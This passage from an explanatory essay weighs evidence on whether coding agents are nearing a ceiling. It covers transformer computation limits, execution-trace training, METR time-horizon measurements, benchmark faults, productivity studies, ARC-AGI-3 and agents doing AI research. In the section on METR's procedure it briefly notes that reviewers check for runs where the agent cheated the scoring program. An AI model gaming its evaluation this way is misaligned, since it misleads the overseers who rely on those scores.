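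The researchers also compared AOCI with working agents on 19 development tasks, and they report no defects with AOCI and 39 with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode combined. However, members of the research team ran every task on systems they had built themselves, and they have applied for patents on the method. The model that looked for defects also had the full index in its context, which may have favoured code written from that index. The question-answering test is better evidence, but it didn't include an agent that could run its own searches.

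### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The objection also has a theoretical form. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of computation before producing its next token, however long the program in its context. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates can compute "and", "or" and "not", and can check whether more than half of their inputs are 1.

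Suppose a model has to predict what longest_run returns for the list refresh, refresh, login, refresh. It can write down the variables after each pass through the loop:

| Pass | Event | current | best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | refresh | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | refresh | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | login | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | refresh | 1 | 2 |

Each row depends only on the row above and one event. If the model doesn't write out the rows, it has to get from the list to the answer within its layers. For this loop, a shortcut is to examine every stretch of the list in parallel and pick the longest that contains only refreshes.

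Other loops have no known shortcut of this kind. Suppose each iteration shuffles the values of five variables in its own way, for example with "a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, e, d". Finding the final values is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, no transformer can solve this task in one forward pass for loops of every length.

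The theorem is less restrictive at practical lengths. A model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results the same way, so 128 shuffles take seven rounds. An 80-layer model could have enough depth for that, though it may not learn the method.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. Each token the model writes starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the output. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that with polynomially many written steps, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The single-pass result therefore limits a model that answers at once, but not a coding agent that reasons in text. However, the agent has to write longer outputs, and a mistake in one row of the table can spoil all the later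 rows.

### A model trained on execution traces

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a transformer with 32 billion parameters that Meta trained to write such tables. Besides ordinary code, its training data included records of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. Each record alternates between a line of code and the values of the local variables, much like the table for longest_run. The data also included three million recorded attempts by coding agents to repair or extend real projects.

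The finished model correctly predicted 94.3% of CruxEval's outputs when it first reasoned in ordinary language, 87.7% when it wrote a full trace, and 66.6% when it answered directly. Writing the trace took less than half as many tokens as reasoning in ordinary language. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real bugs, the model solved 53.9% of the tasks in a single attempt, and 65.8% when it generated 16 candidate repairs and used tests to choose among them.

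These scores don't show what the traces contributed. To find out, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of data. Each row of the table adds one kind of data to the row above.

| Training data | CruxEval outputs predicted | SWE-bench Verified solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Plus changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Plus execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
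| Plus recorded agent attempts | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Traces greatly improved output prediction but did not improve bug repair. This is a single comparison with small models, but it suggests that a poor understanding of execution wasn't what limited these models on SWE-bench, perhaps because an agent there can run the code. In competitive programming, however, *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports better performance from models that simulate their own solutions step by step and use the predicted results to choose between solutions or correct them.

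Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined where Meta's model fails. When the task was to shuffle five variables, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. It had usually copied the next command wrongly, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps. So the transformer could keep track of the variables as long as it wrote them down at each step.

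Text strings made up 46% of the CruxEval outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. Tokenisation is a plausible explanation. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but in "a-.-.b" the tokenizer cuts the characters differently and that token never appears, so a model that has to split the text at "-." can't find it by matching tokens. Rahmani also chained together string functions that the model handled correctly about 95% of the time on their own. If errors were independent, chains of five would succeed about 79% of the time, but only 25% did. Chains for other types of data all succeeded, although there were only ten per type. Confirming that tokenisation is the cause would require testing a similar model that reads individual characters.

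### What running the code leaves open

An agent doesn't need to simulate a program that it can run. It can call longest_run on the four events and get 2, and the interpreter splits "a-.-.b" correctly however the tokenizer divides it. Running a program also reveals errors that models are bad at predicting. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2 predicted the right kind of error in only 15% of cases where a program would crash, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for an ordinary output.

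Programmers also run code to find out what it does, so for practical work it hardly matters whether the understanding belongs to the agent or the interpreter. The agent still has to choose what to run and interpret the result, and a run covers only the inputs it used. For example, no finite run can prove that a program will never stop. Meta's model had to reason from the text about whether programs would stop, and it was right for 94% of the 230 programs in a preliminary test.

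Some mistakes don't produce errors. In one of the systems in *AOCI*, two agents added a field to the program but left it out of four database queries. The language, Go, checks types before a program runs, but it silently set the missing field to zero. Another agent misread the purpose of an existing database column and added a redundant one. The program can run with both columns, but developers later have to keep them consistent.

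An agent also can't learn what a program is for by running it. If the developer wanted the total number of refreshes, longest_run should return 3 instead of 2, but both versions run without error. A test can detect the difference only if its author knew which number was right. The syntax tree and the data-flow graph don't contain the program's purpose either. The agent has to get it from the request, from a record of earlier decisions or by asking the developer, and all of these reach the model as ordinary text.

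## Whether the measured trends show a ceiling

Coding agents should struggle first on long jobs if they are limited by the compute attention requires, a lack of memory or the treatment of code as flat tokens. A long job usually involves more code, more earlier decisions to track and more chances for one misread dependency to spoil later work. In that case, agents might keep improving at ten-minute repairs, but their progress on jobs that take a programmer a day should slow. People who argue from trends say this progress hasn't slowed, and their main evidence is a graph of the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

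### How METR estimates a time horizon

The graph comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure it uses, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. The AI agent being tested makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

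METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the chance is one half when t = h, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points give b ≈ 0.58. The curve then predicts 90% success on tasks of about 7 minutes and 20% on tasks of about 52 hours, so a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is still unreliable on much shorter tasks.

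A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always solves with tasks it never solves. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series up to November 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The first four rows of the table come from that release.

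| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days. For models released since 2024, METR's January estimate of the doubling time was 89 days, and later estimates are closer to four months. None of these rates suggests that progress slowed as tasks grew from minutes to hours.

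The individual values are much less certain than the direction. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, and changing the tasks raised it by more than half. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

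Equal multiples of human task time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the growth in time horizons after GPT-4 easier to achieve, but not the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past that range.

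Most of the original tasks in the series took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable even on the larger set. Adding longer tasks is expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

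Estimates for newer models therefore rely on indirect methods. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the old relation between the index and the time horizon still holds where nobody has tested it. In September, METR relied on five difficult tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

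METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

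### Why a long task need not fill the context

A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent runs or how much it reads. A programmer may spend two days on a bug whose fix changes three lines. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less. If the context grows at the average rate per step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, a million-token window has room for more than 500 steps without compaction.

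METR doesn't count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many people or model calls could each search part of the text. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

Rising time horizons show that agents can handle longer chains of dependent work within one session. The tasks are self-contained, so they are much weaker evidence of whether an agent can work in a company's code base of many millions of tokens. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with little background could do in two hours, not someone familiar with the project.

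### How two benchmarks lost their standing

The other popular graph of progress showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs with tests to check the repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and stopped treating the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

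The two faults distort the graph in opposite directions. The audit implies at least 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If their tests accepted only the original repair, a model that had never seen the answers could not score above about 84%, however well it programmed. The graph would level off there, which would look like a ceiling on ability. A model that remembered the original repairs could score higher without being better at fixing new bugs.

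OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as the replacement, but contamination and faulty tests later made it less credible too. Neither benchmark is now good evidence for or against a ceiling. METR's horizon tasks are less exposed to contamination because many are private, though private tests can also contain mistakes.

### The port of Bun

A single large project can test the claim that an agent cannot complete work much bigger than its context window, which benchmarks don't test. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. It used about 50 workflows, and Sumner was the only supervising engineer. At roughly ten tokens a line, the code comes to more than 5 million tokens, about five times the largest windows in common use.

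Nobody could have checked all the code by reading it, because that would have meant reading nearly 49,000 lines a day for 11 days. Sumner could rely on tests instead. A port rewrites a program's code but keeps its behaviour, which suits agents for several reasons. Almost everything the new program should do can be determined from the old one, and an existing test suite can be used to find where the two differ without anyone first writing down the requirements. Much of the work can also be split into files or modules for separate agents to translate, so by METR's definition the port is partly a collection of shorter tasks.

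Sumner has worked for Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a commercial reason to show what agents can do. But the job was large enough to refute a strong version of the first premise, that the context window caps the size of the program an agent can work on. It doesn't test whether an agent could have designed Bun, or whether the new code will be easy to change in two years.

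### What happens in ordinary work

Controlled trials with working programmers have shown less favorable results than the time-horizon measurements. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects the developers knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. These were mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

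This result is compatible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon. METR's contractors start a task with no background, but these developers knew their projects, which often had strict unwritten standards. An agent that outperforms a newcomer can still slow down an expert who has to explain the task and correct its work.

The tools have changed since the 2025 trial. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR no longer trusts this measurement. Many developers had refused to submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and if AI helped most with those tasks, the true saving was larger than the estimate. The follow-up weakens the 2025 trial as evidence about present tools, but it doesn't establish a large gain.

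Larger studies of output show that writing code faster doesn't speed up everything else as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Review, testing, decisions about what to build and users' limited attention could all explain the difference. The gap matters for claims about economic effects, but agents could be improving quickly while the rest of the process limits what gets released and used.

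The best data on real tasks come from OpenAI, which tracks how often agents complete its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates by the estimated human time for a task:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a rough estimate of the task length agents can handle at a given success rate. The length at 50% success rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. The length at 80% success rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, but these two figures are rough extrapolations well outside the range of the data.

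The technology writer Ramez Naam's main criticism is that reliable performance has grown slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes for those inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates that convert general capability scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors, and an expert in a project may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the horizon for real work is still lower by another factor of three or four.

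Naam's comparison shows that a METR horizon does not measure how long a job people should hand to an agent unsupervised. His claim about slow growth is harder to judge, because researchers choose what they delegate. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, success rates understate the progress. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

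### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. It may duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's style or lack documentation. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the projects in its developer trial. The model passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its patches was ready to merge. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human-written patches.

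These agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments. The results therefore show how much test scores overstate the quality of the finished work, but not that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. An agent that receives the comments may fix many of the faults in a second attempt, though someone then has to review the code twice.

Problems that build up over months are harder to catch in review. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. Development sped up sharply after adoption, but only temporarily. Code complexity and warnings from automated checkers rose and stayed high, and both were linked to slower development later in the study's statistical model. Teams that adopt a tool may differ from those that don't, and Cursor's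 early users had weaker models than today's.

A randomised experiment found no such harm. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues had developers add a feature to a web application with or without AI, then gave the results to other developers to extend without AI. The second group took about as long with either kind of code and produced work of about the same quality. One small feature may be too little for complexity to accumulate, so both studies could be right. If code written by agents does become harder to change, agents would face a ceiling that appears only after many changes to the same program. METR's horizon tasks cannot show this ceiling because each task ends after one job.

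### Gains from the model, the harness and the budget

Progress in any of these measures may come from a better model, a better harness or more spending on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most models in METR's early series ran in the same simple harness, so that series mostly isolates the effect of the model. METR now picks from several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Even with a fixed harness, a newer model may write far more reasoning before it acts, so part of its improvement may come from higher spending.

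A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. ShellBench tested models in several harnesses on everyday tasks with email, calendars and spreadsheets. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the Pi harness and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but trailed it in Claude Code. The choice of model generally affected scores more than the choice of harness, but the harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones. These weren't programming tasks, but the long KernelBench runs described earlier also improved greatly once a harness with compaction let the agent continue.

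More spending also improves results, as it did when Meta's Code World Model could write and test several candidate repairs instead of one. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. iXBT also reports that agents' working time per researcher had risen elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days for every calendar day. Much of that time comes from several agents running at once, so it doesn't measure spending per task. OpenAI's published success rates don't show how much of the improvement would remain if budgets had stayed at their March level.

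METR has proposed a measure that includes these costs. It is called the expenditure horizon, and it is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test, in which six models tried to speed up a heavily optimised program for training a small language model. Human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 on each 1% of extra speed. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing beyond random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, above which a person was cheaper. The agents do reach a cost limit in this test, but it rose from nothing to thousands of dollars between generations of models.

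Even a faster trend doesn't show what caused it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that scores on well-specified tests at Anthropic were rising roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

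### Ceilings that the trends can and cannot detect

The time horizons are strong evidence against a ceiling on self-contained programming tasks that take people up to several hours and whose results a program can check. Models that read code as a flat sequence of tokens and keep no memory between sessions progressed through that whole range in about three years, so any harm from those features wasn't enough to stop progress there. The Bun port supports the same conclusion for a program several times larger than the context window, at least when tests already define success.

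A somewhat higher ceiling could still exist without showing in the measurements. Many processes follow an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at some maximum K. On the simplest such curve, a quantity y grows at a rate of r × (1 − y/K). If the horizon is now 16 hours and the maximum is 320 hours, or eight working weeks, growth would be only 5% slower than at the start. The interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to show a change that small. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting such a curve to its data, since small differences in the early points lead to very different maximums.

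A visible slowdown wouldn't prove the sceptic right either. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that this share cannot keep rising so fast. Progress would then slow even if attention, memory and tokens imposed no limit.

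Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's November update offers early evidence of that difference. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The original horizon tasks left out this kind of work.

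The trends provide the least evidence about the objection from memory. METR's agents start each task with no experience of the earlier ones, and METR doesn't score them on whether they would do better the next time. An agent's ability to learn from its work over months would therefore not affect its score.

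## From writing code to general intelligence

The claim that coding assistants "lead to" general intelligence can mean two things. On the direct route, the assistant's own design becomes a general intelligence as developers improve its training, context and harness. On the indirect route, assistants speed up AI research until people and machines find a better design. That design may have little in common with the assistant, so even an assistant that forgets every session could help bring about general intelligence this way.

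The sceptic's premises about attention, memory and tokens mainly concern the direct route. Suppose an agent tests a thousand variants of a new memory system for language models. The agent spends a lot of compute on attention, loses its context after every session and reads the training code as flat tokens. If one variant works, the next model can have the memory that this agent lacks.

The same faults could still slow the indirect route by making agents worse at research. An agent that can't build on months of failed experiments may repeat them, though a researcher who remembers the failures can make up for this by directing the agent. To argue that the faults block the indirect route, the sceptic would have to show that they make agents nearly useless to researchers. This is a much stronger claim than that agents will never become general intelligences themselves.

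### Three definitions of general intelligence

Whether the direct route is open depends on what general intelligence (AGI) means. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an engineer who is building a chatbot product, defines AGI as a system that matches or beats people at essentially any cognitive task. The definition in earlier sections is weaker and requires only that a system do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Neither definition specifies how the system learns, so a model with enough training and good notes could qualify even if its weights never change after training.

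François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how many it already has. A model trained on millions of programs may write excellent code and still count as unintelligent by this definition if it needs thousands of examples to learn anything new. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, takes a similar view on its *Leaderboard*, which plots each model's score against its cost per task.

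A third definition, quoted in the Entrepreneur piece, is "the point where you can trust the output without checking". Few people would meet this standard either, since programmers routinely review each other's code.

| Definition | Where coding agents stand | Alleged fault that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Does most cognitive work as well as skilled people | Strong on programming tasks that a program can check, weaker on work that requires judgment | Whichever one lowers the quality of the work |
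| Learns new skills as efficiently as people | Near human level in closed puzzle games, with little evidence of improvement over months | Lack of lasting memory |
| People can trust its output without checking | Far short, with OpenAI's agents failing most of its researchers' longer tasks | Any that causes errors nobody notices |

People who accept the same test results can therefore disagree about whether AGI exists. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips such models run on, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded, guessing that people will one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that outperform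 people in some narrow fields but are unreliable in others.

### Learning new games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of the learning definition. It puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games, where the agent has to learn how each game works and what counts as winning by playing it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this takes four abilities: exploring, building a model that predicts what happens next, choosing a goal, and planning towards it while correcting mistakes.

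Models were very bad at this at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The next table gives later results for OpenAI's models, with the cost of the whole run where ARC Prize or TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports it.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | – |
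| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain between two models released in the same year.

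The harness accounts for the other 37 points, and OpenAI had already found a similar effect with the older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when the company let Sol keep its reasoning and turned on compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with these changes.

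It is unclear which part of the adapter helps most. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to none, which should have left little reasoning to preserve, so some other way of managing the history may matter more. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

These results support part of the sceptic's case about memory, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning plays much worse. But OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the harness, not the transformer. Astra's weights also stayed fixed during the games, so it learned how each one worked only from its context. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

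By Chollet's definition, this is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn something new efficiently. But it covers only learning within a game. The scores don't show whether playing 99 games makes Astra better at the hundredth, which is closer to what Patel means by learning on the job. ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. According to Live Science, the foundation points out that its puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike most real work.

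### What sceptics think is missing

Several well-known researchers doubt the direct route for reasons other than tokens and the computation attention requires. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world changes when someone acts in it. The code experiments described earlier are relevant to this claim because small transformers learned to track variables and Meta's Code World Model could predict the effect of each line of a program. ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to model a world it has never seen, and Astra modeled these worlds well enough to beat most levels efficiently.

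A strong version of LeCun's claim, that these models cannot represent how anything changes, is therefore hard to defend. A weaker version is still defensible, because programs and puzzle games are much simpler than a kitchen or a company. Programs and games follow fixed rules, and the agent can observe nearly everything that matters.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise unreliably outside their training data. In tests by Spiess and colleagues, changing the inputs to short functions lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy but not Gemini 3 Pro's. Some models evidently do generalise unreliably, but not every transformer does, at least for short functions.

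Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects that it will take years to build the abilities agents still lack, including the ability to keep learning. His objection is mainly about timing, so it doesn't rule out the direct route.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, rejects the direct route. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but leaves no clear way to go far beyond existing human knowledge. The human brain shows that another kind of algorithm exists. Deaf children in Nicaragua, for example, created a grammatical language without having one to copy.

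Byrnes also argues that a person who takes a job running a restaurant just starts work and figures it out, whereas a language model's developers might collect thousands of files from restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant to train it. He thinks AGI may be near, and expects the better algorithm to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years. But he thinks language models will help the algorithm's inventors only as ordinary software does, so he sees little promise in the indirect route either.

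Reinforcement learning weakens the argument that a model trained to imitate human work can't go beyond it. If a program can check a proof or measure an algorithm's speed, developers can reward a model for results that no person has produced. This works less well for running a restaurant, where the reward comes slowly and depends on many things besides the model's decisions.

Dario Amodei, by contrast, thinks that broad training and long contexts may provide most of the benefit of learning on the job, so the present design could get most of the way to general intelligence. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, relies more on automating research. In it, companies first automate programming, then AI research, and the automated researchers solve the remaining problems. LeCun could be right about today's language models and this scenario could still happen, as long as those models are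 good enough to help develop the design that replaces them.

### Why code may be a special case

The direct route requires success at programming to carry over to other work. It might not, because programming has three advantages that other work may lack. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, often with its full history of changes. Compilers and tests can check an answer in seconds at almost no cost. A programmer's tools work through text, so a language model can use nearly all of them.

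Drafting contracts is harder to train a model for than coding. Most contracts are private, so there is less training data. A lawyer may find out whether a clause was any good only if the parties end up in a dispute, possibly years later. Developers can pay experienced lawyers to grade drafts, but each grade costs far more than running a test, and good lawyers may disagree. Representing the work as text is the smallest problem, because contracts are already text.

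In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. They think fast progress is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. That could mean solutions to famous mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

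The available evidence is consistent with this. In METR's November tests, models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. In ShellBench, agents failed more than a third of their attempts at everyday office tasks, even though all of the tasks can be done through software. Text-based tools are evidently not enough on their own.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey is weak evidence about what current models can do, because firms adopt tools slowly and most of the past three years came before today's agents.

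There is also some evidence of transfer. An executive at Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, praised Astra for checking which claims in a document lacked support, but his comment appeared in OpenAI's launch material, so it is closer to an advertisement than a test. A better reason to expect transfer is that much office work includes parts a program can check, such as whether figures add up or a cited case exists. Coding agents may take over those parts first and leave people the decisions that are hard to grade.

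### How much AI research agents can do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that staff wrote all their code by hand until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that write entire files. According to company figures in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

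OpenAI measures the use of agents by spending, and a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's daily spending rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as Astra.

Lines of code and dollars show that researchers use agents heavily, but an agent can write a lot of code for uninformative experiments. Anthropic took a more direct measure by comparing its models' choices with its researchers' choices at decision points in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and choosing the next step in a project that people have set up is easier than choosing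 the project.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The research questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics processors. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

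The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was poor judgment. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tested six statistics from inside a model, found no useful signal and concluded that there was none, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". A separate copy of the model, acting as a referee, had made the same criticism. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of running a better study. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

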